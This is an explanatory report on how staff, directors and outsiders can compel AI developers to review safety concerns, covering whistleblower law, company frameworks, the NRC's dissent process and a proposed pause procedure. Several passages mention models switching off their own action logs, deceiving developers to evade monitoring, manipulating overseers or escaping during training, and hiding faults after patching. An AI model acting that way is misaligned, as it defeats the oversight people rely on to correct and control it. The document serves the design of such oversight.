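# How staff, directors, investors and outsiders can force an AI developer to review a safety concern

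## What it means to force a safety review

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its managers normally decide which models to train, test and release. Some people who cannot overrule those managers still have a right to demand a safety review, which the developer must then carry out whether or not management agrees. A safety review is a documented examination of a stated concern by people with authority to recommend or order a change.

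Suppose a developer plans to release a model in two weeks. An engineer who ran the tests found that the model sometimes switches off the software that logs its actions. A director has read the test summary and thinks the safeguards are too weak. An outside biologist hired to probe the model got closer to a dangerous recipe than she expected. The chief executive has listened to all three and still thinks the model is safe enough. The director has one vote on the board, and the engineer and the biologist have none. All three can complain, but whether the company then has to review their concerns depends on what rights they hold.

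### The "Right to Warn" letter

Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies publicly demanded such rights on 4 June 2024 in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Seven signed by name and six anonymously. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. The signatories asked companies for four commitments. First, companies should drop agreements that forbid risk-related criticism, and should not punish critics by withholding pay they have already earned. Second, they should set up a verifiably anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. Third, they should support a culture of open criticism and let staff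 speak publicly as long as they protect trade secrets. Fourth, they should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

These requests are about letting people raise a warning safely. The signatories set no deadline for a company to reply and did not ask for a duty to investigate or act. The lack of a deadline weakens the fourth request most, because without one nobody can tell whether a process has failed or is just slow. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who signed the letter, gave an example of a deadline in his essay *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. He imagined a company whose policy allows 30 days to tell an employee how it will address her concern. She hears nothing and goes to a reporter, sharing as little confidential detail as she can. Saunders described the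 four requests as principles that would need more working out, so the 30 days are his own illustration, not a demand by the group.

### Four strengths of right

The weakest right is the right to be heard, which requires only that somebody receive the concern. OpenAI already had an anonymous integrity hotline when the letter appeared, The Decoder reported, but a hotline by itself gives callers only this right.

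A right to be answered also requires management to reply, as at Saunders's imaginary company. Management can satisfy it with a letter explaining why it will do nothing. The letter is still useful because it records management's reason, and a director or regulator can hold the managers to that reason later.

If someone has the right to demand a safety review, managers cannot refuse to hold one. Anthropic has given this right to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the company's board. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models every three to six months, and its Responsible Scaling Policy requires it to commission an external review of all or part of the report if the Trust asks. The Trust must also approve the reviewers. They receive a nearly unredacted version of the report, assess its reasoning, state where they disagree and recommend ways to reduce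 the risk. Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. Its models stay in use during the review, and it does not have to follow the recommendations.

The strongest right is stop authority, the power to halt training, testing or release until someone has examined the concern. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the nonprofit's board, can order a release halted. Stop authority differs from a pause that management chooses for itself. In August 2026, OpenAI said that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks, according to the Free Press Journal (*OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). This shows that the company was willing to stop, but not that a worried employee could have made it stop.

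A review does not necessarily halt a release. In the example above, a 30-day review that begins two weeks before release ends sixteen days after the public has the model.

### Who decides, and under what rules

Up to four groups share authority at a frontier developer. Management makes the decisions, and a safety group made up of staff advises it. The board can usually overrule management, and at some companies a nonprofit or a trust has powers over the board or alongside it.

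Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the chief executive or a designee makes all final decisions, including the decision to accept any risk that remains after safeguards. A Safety Advisory Group, described in the accompanying announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, as a team of internal safety leaders, reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. Leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. Leadership may also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster", in the framework's term. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports, and the board can reverse management's decisions.

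OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting this framework, so the details may change, but the broad arrangement was still recognisable that November. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use inside the company, and another before it goes to outside customers. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, under the SSC's oversight. These compulsory reviews are tied to stages in the company's own schedule, so a dissenter who wants a review at another time has to persuade someone to hold it.

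At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, make the "ultimate determination" on a Risk Report and the plans that follow from it. The board and the Trust are told afterwards. The report needs approval from both only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that the company adds little to the dangers other developers' models already create. External review is compulsory, even if nobody requests it, when a report covers "highly capable" models and leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The chief executive, the officer, the board or the Trust can each declare that too much is missing. Anthropic decides whether a model counts as highly capable, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, calls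 that threshold a very high bar.

Both companies' documents are company safety frameworks, which are policies describing how a developer identifies, measures and limits catastrophic risks, and why it thinks the remaining risk is acceptable. Twelve companies published frameworks after a 2024 summit of governments and AI companies in Seoul. Anthropic (2026) called its own a "voluntary framework" when announcing the third version, but frameworks are less voluntary than they were. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. In the EU, companies that sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must submit one to the European Commission's AI Office. OpenAI wrote a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet both sets of rules. The law gives a framework's promises some force,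 but a regulator can enforce only what the company chose to promise or what the rules require.

The companies' voluntary commitments are mostly loose. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Executives typically had final authority, and phrases such as "as appropriate" qualified the most important commitments. Seven of the twelve scored 10% or less on whether anyone inside the company has the job of challenging management. The scores measure published text, and a company may do more in practice than it writes down, but someone trying to force a review can invoke only the written commitments.

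These frameworks are loose for respectable reasons. Nobody knows yet which safety practices work for these systems, and Stelling and colleagues report the argument that rigid commitments can distort a company's assessment of risk. A developer that binds itself to fixed limits may also fall behind one that does not. Companies also probably wrote the frameworks to manage models, so the triggers for a review are events such as a test result or a launch, and hardly ever a disagreement between people.

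A company can also rewrite its framework. The Trust's right to request a review dates only from a revision on 29 April 2026, according to Anthropic's (2026) version history, and a later revision could remove it. The policy went through eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them in 2026.

### The parts of a working right

A right to demand a review needs a holder, a threshold, a duty, a deadline, a default rule, an escalation route and protection against retaliation. Existing policies usually have only some of these, and each gap gives management a different way to avoid the review.

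The holder is whoever may make the demand. OpenAI wrote in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it "may" seek input from outside experts, which leaves the choice with the company. Under such a clause, the biologist in the example cannot insist on anything, however alarming her result. The threshold is the number or share of people who must support a demand before it binds. If the rules don't set one and two of seven directors ask for a review, the company can delay it by disputing whether two is enough.

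The duty is what the developer must do once the threshold for a review is met. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets any employee report a possible violation of the framework or a problem with how the company applies it, and commits the company to track such reports and "appropriately investigate" them. The threshold is low, since one employee is enough. But the company judges what is appropriate, and an engineer who believes that the framework itself overlooks a hazard has no violation to report. The clause also sets no response deadline, the time within which the developer must acknowledge, answer or decide, so OpenAI could release a model during an investigation without breaking this commitment.

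A default rule settles what happens if no decision comes in time, for example whether the company releases the model or holds it back. Drafters easily forget to include one, and without it a scheduled launch goes ahead even if the reviewers have not finished. Anthropic's external reviewers receive the Risk Report within a week of when the board and the Trust do, after the chief executive has approved it. Anthropic says it will try to have external reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, and that it may later require this.

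Escalation means passing an unresolved concern to a body with more authority or independence. Google DeepMind once named three internal councils in its framework. Stelling and colleagues found that the next version replaced the names with "appropriate governance function", so outsiders can no longer tell which body would take up an unresolved concern. Anthropic promised a route to members of the board for concerns about the officer who receives concerns. Saunders's example of a bad route is a telephone line to a single director who can work out who is calling and would rather avoid embarrassment.

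Without protection against retaliation, people don't use the other parts. Saunders points to OpenAI, which threatened departing staff with the loss of their vested equity (shares they had already earned) unless they signed a promise not to criticise the company. Even a perfectly drafted review procedure would have done little for an employee who stood to lose most of her savings by starting it.

### The case for and against

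The people who first see a hazard seldom decide what to do about it. Engineers see the logs, while the chief executive sees a summary and has a launch date and a competitor to consider. The "Right to Warn" signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about their systems that outsiders do not, have only weak obligations to share it, and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower protection covers illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. An employee who sees a dangerous but lawful release therefore has no offence to report. Other hazardous industries address the same problem by separating the people who assess a risk from those who profit from taking it. A right to demand a review is more modest than a veto, because managers still make the decision but must examine the concern first.

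The main objection is delay. OpenAI evidently had this in mind when it denied its safety group the power to filibuster and told it to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". A demand is easy to make, but answering it may occupy the company's best safety staff for weeks and keep them from hazards they consider worse. Another objection is the risk of leaks, because each review lets more people learn how a system works. People could also use the right to pursue some other quarrel. Saunders supports these rights, but his examples of misuse include an employee who files trade secrets as a safety concern in the hope that they will get out, and another who uses a forum for safety updates to attack her manager. He invented both examples, so they don't show how common such behaviour would be.

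How serious these problems are depends on how the rules are written. Delay comes mostly from the power to stop work, so a review that runs while work continues avoids most of it but sometimes finishes too late. The risk of leaks depends on who receives the concern. Anthropic requires its external reviewers to keep confidential information secret but otherwise leaves them free to publish criticism. Personal quarrels are harder to deal with. A higher threshold for forcing a review would screen many of them out, but it would also screen out a lone engineer who is right. If only three people have seen the test results and the rule requires ten signatures, at least seven people would have to vouch for something they have not seen.

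## How staff can file a concern that must be answered

Under California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, a single employee who works on safety at a large frontier developer can file a concern anonymously, and the company must then send that employee a monthly progress update. The law does not require the company to decide whether the employee was right.

### California's SB 53

Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a "covered employee" as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include a theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to injury or property damage, and a loss of control that kills or injures someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to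 provoke deception. The engineer in the earlier example, whose tests caught a model switching off its logs, almost certainly qualifies. A product engineer who stumbled on the same logs might not, and the outside biologist doesn't if she is a contractor.

A covered employee can report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon; carried out a cyberattack or something like a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that gives thousands of people slightly harmful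 medical advice falls outside this definition, however many it hurts in total.

She can also report a breach of the state's transparency rules for frontier developers, which will often be easier. If her company has broken a promise in its published safety framework, she can point to that promise instead of having to show that 50 people might die.

No frontier developer may punish staff for making these reports, but only a "large" one must run an internal channel for them. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections* gives the threshold as annual revenue above $500 million. Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, in FindLaw's text, requires a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports. Each month the company must tell the reporter the status of its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter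 it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the reporter has accused of wrongdoing.

The statute doesn't set a standard for the investigation or a deadline for closing the case, and it doesn't require a finding or a remedy. A company could apparently comply by writing "still under review" every month for two years. If the engineer files her concern two weeks before the planned release, her first update may arrive two weeks after the release, and the directors may not see her concern for up to three months. The quarterly report to directors probably matters more than the monthly update, because directors who have received it can't later claim they weren't told.

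SB 53 is much tougher on a company that punishes an employee for reporting a concern than on one that ignores her report. If she sues for retaliation, she only has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can order temporary relief during the case, and an appeal does not suspend that order. The judge must consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other employees from reporting. If she wins, she may recover attorney's fees.

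An employee may use the internal channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has "reasonable cause" to believe it. Someone acting on a sincere hunch can therefore file a report but may not be protected if the company identifies her.

From 1 January 2027, the state's Attorney General must publish anonymised information each year about the employee reports that office has reviewed, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. This won't include concerns raised only inside a company, so outsiders will learn little about how companies handle them.

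### The EU's time limits

The EU's 2019 Whistleblowing Directive sets firmer deadlines. Employers must acknowledge an internal report within seven days and, within three months of acknowledging it, tell the reporter what action they have taken or plan to take, and why. Since 2 August 2026 the directive has also covered reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act. An employee can use it if she thinks her company skipped a model evaluation that the Act requires, but not to report a hazard that breaks no EU rule.

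The directive protects many more people than SB 53 does. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists contractors, former employees, job applicants, suppliers, shareholders and board members among those protected in its appendix for EU countries. The biologist would therefore have protection in the EU that she lacks under SB 53.

EU law may protect a reporter who goes public after she has used the proper channels and nobody has taken appropriate action by the deadline. This resembles Saunders's imaginary 30-day policy, except that the law sets the time limit. The law requires only that she get an answer, not that anyone review her concern.

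### Reporting channels and resolution channels

SB 53 and the EU directive both create reporting channels, which get a concern to somebody who might act on it and may oblige that person to reply. A resolution channel goes further by requiring a named official to decide the disagreement on its merits and give reasons, and it usually allows an appeal.

The US State Department's Dissent Channel, which lets diplomats send their disagreements with policy directly to senior officials, shows that a reply can achieve little. *Stifling Dissent* (2020), a report by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), found that dissenters normally receive a response within 60 days but have no guarantee that it will address their argument. Some former employees told POGO that recent replies merely restated the administration's position. Joseph Cassidy, a diplomat who challenged the embassy's political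 strategy in Iraq, doesn't recall getting a formal response. Long afterwards he heard informally that his memo had merit, but not enough to stop the strategy from going ahead.

Staff have used the channel only about five to ten times a year for most of its history. A reply deadline doesn't seem enough to make people trust a process, at least where they expect a form letter and worry about their careers.

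### The Differing Professional Opinion process, step by step

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the country's nuclear plants, has a resolution channel for its own staff. An employee who disagrees with an established agency position can file a Differing Professional Opinion (DPO). If the position is still a draft, she uses a separate non-concurrence process. The NRC (2023) set out the DPO procedure in a directive of July 2023, with these steps and time targets:

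1. The employee first discusses the disagreement with managers, unless special circumstances prevent it. She then files a form describing the agency's position, her own view, the likely consequences if the agency rejects that view, and some alternatives. One person is enough, though a group may file together. She can suggest people for the review panel.
2. A programme manager screens the filing within 10 business days. He can turn away an issue that the same person has raised before, unless she has significant new information, and he must explain any rejection. He may then spend another 10 business days trying to settle the matter informally. If that fails, the filing goes forward.
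3. The agency sets up a panel within 10 business days. It normally has three members, one of them from the employee's list if she supplied one. Its chair is a senior manager or adviser, normally from another office, and can't be her immediate supervisor or that supervisor's boss. As far as possible, the agency leaves out anyone who helped form the disputed position.
4. The panel agrees a written summary of the issues with the employee, so that it doesn't answer a question she never asked. It reviews records, interviews people and may bring in outside experts. Her motives and qualifications should play no part. The panel has 75 business days to report.
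5. The director of the office or region that issued the disputed document normally makes the decision, within 30 business days of receiving the report. The panel's recommendations don't bind him. He must give the employee written reasons and set completion dates for any follow-up work.
6. The employee has 15 business days to appeal to the NRC's executive director for operations or, for some offices, to the commissioners themselves. The original decision-maker responds in writing to her objections, and the target for the whole appeal is 77 business days. Contractors can file a DPO but can't appeal.

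The targets for the first five steps add up to 135 business days, or about six months. An employee who appeals on the last permitted day could wait more than ten months in all, even if everyone meets their targets. The agency can also grant extensions.

The fifth step is the weak point, because the deciding official usually runs the office whose position the employee is disputing. An AI developer that copied this rule would have the head of product decide an objection to his own launch. The NRC reduces the problem by separating the investigation from the decision. The employee should receive both the panel's report and the director's reasons, so that if the director overruled three knowledgeable colleagues who agreed with her, she knows and can say so in her appeal.

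The NRC doesn't accept anonymous DPOs, and may refer them to its investigators instead. An employee who wants confidentiality can give an unsigned filing to a manager, or to the programme manager, who agrees to act as her surrogate. The surrogate files it and carries questions and answers between her and the panel, which has to agree with her on what the issues are. According to the directive, the surrogate can't always keep her identity secret. In a small technical field, colleagues could also guess who wrote a filing from its subject.

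### How the process has worked in practice

The NRC has often been slower than its own targets. In Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), the agency's executive director for operations, Mike King, called its past performance "pretty slow" and said he didn't want to spend years on issues that weren't very important. Staff had long complained about the delays. Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, an internal NRC review, gathered more than 400 concerns about the DPO and non-concurrence processes from staff, managers and outside groups. The agency's tracking data confirmed the complaints about delay.

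In March 2026 the NRC cut its target time for handling a DPO from 135 business days to between 11 and 21, depending on how it ranks the filing's safety significance. It now also checks whether it has already dealt with the same issue, and frees the assigned staff from their other work. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) had recommended faster DPOs, more ways to settle them without escalation, and effort in proportion to the stakes.

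It is too early to know whether a review this fast can still be thorough. The panel stage alone used to have a target of 75 business days, several times the new limit for the entire process. King said the reviews would be just as thorough. Some of the old delay was probably waiting time, because reviewers had to fit the work around their normal jobs. The evidence so far comes from two pilots, which took an average of 7.5 business days. Both were non-concurrences, where the agency has not yet committed to a position, and DPOs may be harder to settle quickly.

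A frontier developer would need something at least this fast. The engineer in the example has two weeks, or ten business days, before release, so even the NRC's quickest new target would be a day too late.

The evidence on outcomes is poor. Nuclear News reported that staff start one of the two processes about ten times a year or fewer, so there are few cases to learn from. Harrison found that the tracking systems held data for testing complaints about delay, but not other complaints, such as that reviewers weren't objective or that reviews were of low quality. The people he interviewed broadly agreed that the NRC would keep both processes even if no filing ever changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal way to be heard. They also thought that how well participants had lived up to the agency's values would be a better measure of success than the number of filings. Living up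 to those values is a reasonable aim for an employer, but measuring it wouldn't show whether the process catches mistakes about reactors.

There is more evidence about fear of retaliation, and most of it is discouraging. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) described an NRC survey of staff who had raised formal objections. Three quarters reported poor performance reviews afterwards, 63% felt excluded from work activities, and 25% thought the agency had passed them over for promotion. Only 32% said that anyone had fully considered their views before a decision. These are self-reports, and people who lost an argument may blame a bad review on it. But the NRC's inspector general substantiated several of the claims about poor reviews.

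Most NRC employees seem reluctant to use the process. *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* cites surveys showing that only 15% of the agency's workforce would be willing to raise a safety concern through a DPO. It was published by the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns on nuclear safety and is a critic of the agency. The group also reported that in 2015, 13% of staff said fear of reprisal would stop them disclosing a suspected violation of law. The two questions are different, but if only about one in eight is too afraid to report a suspected violation, fear probably doesn't explain why the other 85% would avoid a DPO. Many of them may just think it is slow or won't change anything.

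In January 2018 the NRC circulated a 100-page internal study of reprisal, written by Renee Pedersen, who had run the DPO and non-concurrence programmes for many years. In *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, Lochbaum (2018) took the study as proof that the regulator had the kind of problem it is supposed to look for at power plants. Congress then required the NRC to account for its response, and the agency did so in its *Report to Congress on the Status of Addressing and Implementing the Recommendations*.

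One reason a ban on retaliation doesn't reassure people may be that the penalty for breaking it can be light. In 1994 the US ambassador to Ireland retaliated against two subordinates who had used the State Department's Dissent Channel to oppose her decision on a visa. The department's inspector general confirmed the retaliation the following year, POGO reports. The ambassador received a formal reprimand and kept her job.

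### What the AI companies promise their staff

OpenAI has published its full policy on staff concerns, and the latest version is dated 12 January 2026. The policy covers employees, interns, agents and outside workers. It defines an "AI safety concern" as any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society, which is far broader than SB 53's definition. The engineer, the product engineer and the biologist could all use the policy.

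OpenAI handles safety concerns differently from misconduct. For misconduct, such as fraud or harassment, the company aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and, barring extenuating circumstances, to give an update within 30 days. An investigator gathers documents, interviews people and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or a company policy. For a safety concern, the policy provides no deadline and no appeal, and OpenAI states that the process is not "a formal investigation". The Compliance team consults experts and asks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If they are, the team may close the matter. It may also pass the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee "as appropriate".

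A safety concern can therefore reach people who have the power to stop a release, but Compliance decides whether it gets that far. The engineer thinks the model is unsafe and wants that question answered, but Compliance only has to establish that the executives who disagree with her knew what she knew.

An employee who words her report carefully could get around some of this. OpenAI classes an intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct, so an engineer with evidence that someone knowingly skipped a required test can ask for an investigation, which comes with the 30-day update. If she can't show intent, her report that the company has departed from its *Preparedness Framework* counts as a safety concern instead, but she can still remind Compliance that OpenAI promises in the framework to investigate such reports.

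AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the new version the most comprehensive whistleblowing policy among frontier companies. AIWI campaigns for companies to publish these policies, and it had worked with outside experts to send OpenAI detailed criticism of the 2024 version. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* had found that the older version was general and offered few specific protections. The praise is fair, but few competitors had published a policy to compare with OpenAI's.

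In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, Anthropic said it had a whistleblowing policy but had not made it public (*Indicator Whistleblowing policies*, 2025). The institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) notes that Anthropic had publicly described three channels through which staff can report safety concerns, with confidentiality protections. Anthropic also gave the institute further details about who the policy covers and how it protects people who report outside the company.

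Anthropic has a separate channel for reports that it is breaking its own Responsible Scaling Policy. Staff can notify the Responsible Scaling Officer anonymously, and if the concern is about the officer, they can take it to members of the board. But like OpenAI's framework clause, the channel covers only breaches, not complaints that the policy itself is too weak.

Google DeepMind has not published such a policy, according to AIWI's campaign page, which lists OpenAI as the only AI company that has. The page may be out of date on some companies. It also cites evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their employers' policies. This is unsurprising when outsiders can't read the policies and new recruits can't compare them.

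| Channel | Who receives the concern | Response deadline | Appeal | Anonymity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The company's internal process | Monthly updates, no closing date | None | Yes |
| EU directive | An impartial person or department at the employer | Acknowledgement in 7 days, feedback in 3 months | None | Depends on national law |
| NRC's DPO process | Programme manager, then a panel and a senior official | Target of 11–21 business days, formerly 135 | Yes, under the 2023 directive | Through a surrogate |
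| OpenAI, misconduct | Managers, Compliance, HR, Legal or the Integrity Line | Acknowledgement in 2 business days, update in 30 days | None stated | Yes |
| OpenAI, AI safety | Compliance, directly or through the Integrity Line | None stated | None stated | Yes |
| Anthropic, breaches of its scaling policy | Responsible Scaling Officer, or board members if the concern is about the officer | None published | None published | Yes |
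| Google DeepMind | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published |

All three companies earn far more than $500 million a year, so at least their covered employees in California should get monthly updates, even if company policy doesn't provide for them. None of the companies has published a procedure with a panel or an appeal like the NRC's. OpenAI could add both without giving staff a veto. Its Integrity Line already lets Compliance exchange messages with an anonymous reporter, which would serve much of the surrogate's purpose. The hard part would be finding three people who understand the model, did not help build the case for releasing it, and can set aside their other work for two weeks.

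### Collective demands

None of these channels gives a concern more weight when more people raise it. Under the NRC's directive, a group files the same form as an individual and adds the other names. SB 53 grants its rights to each covered employee separately. Forty engineers with the same concern can each file a report and receive monthly updates, but together they can't require anything of the company that one of them couldn't.

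Staff who act together have therefore mostly relied on publicity. The thirteen signatories of the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter had no legal means of making OpenAI or Google DeepMind accept their four requests. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that OpenAI, which didn't have to reply, said it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 has no legal force either, because an open letter can't bind a company that hasn't agreed to it.

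Public pressure sometimes works anyway. OpenAI published its first policy on raising concerns a few months after a public row over its restrictive non-disclosure agreements, as Transformer recounts. The row led to a written policy that employees can now cite, although OpenAI chose what went into it.

The State Department's Dissent Channel shows how unpredictable the response to a formal dissent can be. In 2016, after a Dissent Channel memo on Syria leaked, then Secretary of State John Kerry met personally with several of the employees who wrote it. In early 2017, more than 1,000 employees signed a dissent memo against President Trump's first travel ban, far more than had ever joined a dissent before. The White House press secretary responded that they "should either get with the program or they can go".

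The legal powers of unions and works councils mostly concern working conditions. In Britain, a union that wins recognition through the statutory procedure gains the right to bargain over pay, hours and holidays. German works councils have a say over technology that can monitor employees, which may include an AI system used in the office, but not over whether the employer may sell a model to the public. About 300 of Google DeepMind's London staff sought to join the Communication Workers Union in 2025, partly over the company's defence contracts, the Financial Times reported that April. Even if Google recognised the union, it would not have to bargain over which models it releases or who may use them unless it separately agreed to do so. A union could ask for a safety review procedure in such an agreement, and if the company signed a legally binding version, staff would have a right that management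 could not change alone.

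## Who may stop work while a concern is reviewed

A right to a review loses most of its value if the developer can finish the disputed work before the reviewers report. This could happen to the engineer in the example even under the NRC's fastest procedure. A late review can still lead a company to withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it is much less useful once the company has published a model's weights, because anyone may have copied them.

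Harm can also occur before release, and a review that finishes just before launch would be too late to prevent it. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that someone could steal the weights of a model used only inside the project, and that a powerful enough model could escape or manipulate its overseers during training.

A temporary halt keeps the work from getting ahead of the review, and it gives management a reason to finish the review quickly. While work continues, management can let a review drag on, since every week brings the launch closer. Once work has stopped, delay costs management money, so it has a reason to find competent reviewers promptly. But the halt has to last as long as the review does, so it matters who may lift it as well as who may start it.

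### A pause procedure for a government project

Hastings-Woodhouse designed her procedure for a hypothetical situation in which the US government has brought the development of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas) into one project under its direct control. She takes no position on whether this is likely or desirable. A pause in a training run would go as follows:

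1. A member of the technical staff suspects that further training could produce an extreme and imminent risk. The model may be trying to break out of its training environment, for example, or becoming persuasive enough to manipulate the people watching it. However junior she is, she can order an immediate halt.
2. She gives the order to a designated point of contact, who carries it out. Senior staff could take turns in this role. Whoever is on duty stays away from the model, so that it can't talk them out of stopping it.
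3. She writes a report justifying the halt. It goes to two internal teams, one that checks compliance with the safety rules and one that estimates risk. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests "within the hour" as an example of a deadline.
4. If the threat seems credible, the concern reaches the project's board and a senior official in the executive branch within several more hours. The longer the pause goes on, the more senior the people who must approve it.
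5. If nobody has resolved the concern by then, the board decides whether to resume training or extend the pause.

Stopping a single training run is technically simple, but getting permission would take time, according to Hastings-Woodhouse. If the project had a single point of contact, an engineer would need to reach only that person. The President could also order a halt, but would have to go through the same contact. The project would cut its data centre off from outside networks for security, so nobody could shut it down remotely.

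The later steps depend on senior people hearing the news quickly, which governments have some experience arranging. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a US system for urgent intelligence, set up in 1959. In its first year, the system cut the time a critical message took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The State Department still runs exercises with a target of under ten minutes. She suggests similar drills for dangerous AI capabilities.

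The proposal is less clear about how a halt ends. Extending a pause requires senior approval, which suggests that training restarts without it. But Hastings-Woodhouse also recommends that, before training resumes, the technical teams present the board with a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that continuing would not pose intolerable risks. She suggests requiring a supermajority to approve the restart. She probably means these requirements for longer pauses, since applying them to every pause would let one junior engineer stop the project for weeks and make the rule about senior approval pointless. Anyone adopting the procedure should specify whether training restarts or stays paused if no senior person has responded by the end of the hour.

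As well as letting individuals stop work, she would require the project to get the board's approval at fixed checkpoints, such as before training begins, before staff use the model internally and before it gets access to more systems. The project couldn't pass a checkpoint unless the technical teams made a convincing safety case. The checkpoints catch hazards that somebody thought to test for in advance, and an engineer could halt a run if others appeared between checkpoints.

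### Sabotage and the weaker alternative

A power this broad invites misuse. An employee working for a rival state could stop the project by pretending to be worried about safety. Where this is a concern, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that staff submit a pause request instead of stopping work themselves. The compliance or risk team must then review the request within a short period, while training continues.

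Whether a request to pause is enough depends on how quickly things could go wrong. Hastings-Woodhouse considers the possibility that an AI system could become radically superhuman within hours or even minutes by improving itself. She calls this speculative, but thinks that nobody has thoroughly rebutted it and that it may be hard to rule out in advance. She therefore argues that the most cautious policy is to let everyone on the project order an immediate pause. She accepts some risk of sabotage, but thinks that requiring senior approval for any pause longer than an hour should reduce it.

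An hour's halt does little harm, so this limit deals well with a single false alarm. It does less to stop someone from halting the run again the next morning. A rule like the NRC's against repeat filings would help. The point of contact would also need to know who gave each order, even if nobody else did.

For a planned release, a pause request would often work nearly as well as a halt because the launch date is known. If reviewers must answer within two days, the engineer in the example still has twelve days before launch. An immediate halt is more useful during training and internal use, when nobody knows how much time there is.

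A halt can cause its own problems if everyone is impatient to end it. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that hasty attempts to patch a model's bad behaviour can end up reinforcing it. A model trained to stop showing a fault may have learned to hide it. The people who want to restart the run should therefore not be the only ones who decide whether the fix has worked.

### What changes at a private company

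Competition between private developers makes it harder to stop work. A single government project could set its own limits without worrying that a less careful American company would overtake it. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks that competition is likely to undermine the limits companies set for themselves. It would also put pressure on the engineer, because many of her colleagues own shares in the company and will resent losing a week if they think a rival is a month behind.

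In the government project, the escalation route ends with a board of technical experts whose authority comes from Congress, and an official outside the project hears about the problem within hours. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, by contrast, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. If OpenAI adopted only the first steps of the government project's procedure, an executive who disagreed with the engineer's decision to stop a run could restart it an hour later.

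To prevent this, a company would have to let someone outside management decide whether the halt continues. At OpenAI the obvious choice is the Safety and Security Committee, which can already halt a release. Its members would have to be reachable at short notice and have technical advice from people who don't report to the executive in question.

Congress would establish the government board's powers by law, so the project's managers couldn't take those powers away. A company can withdraw a stop rule as easily as it can rewrite the rest of its safety framework, unless it has put the rule in a contract. The engineer may also have less legal protection than she expects. California's SB 53 protects covered employees who report a danger, but it is doubtful whether stopping a training run counts as reporting one, so a company's stop rule would need its own ban on retaliation.

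A company could reasonably let any engineer pause training or delay a launch, but ask for agreement from someone more senior before withdrawing a model that is already on sale. Withdrawing a model disrupts everyone who relies on it, while pausing a training run mostly affects people inside the company.

### Sweden's safety representatives

In Sweden, employees who serve as safety representatives can already stop work that their employer wants to continue, and the employer can't lift the stop alone. Every workplace that regularly has five or more employees must have at least one representative. The local union normally appoints the representatives, but the employees do so if no union has a collective agreement with the employer. Chapter 6 of the Government of Sweden's *Work Environment Act* sets out the representatives' powers.

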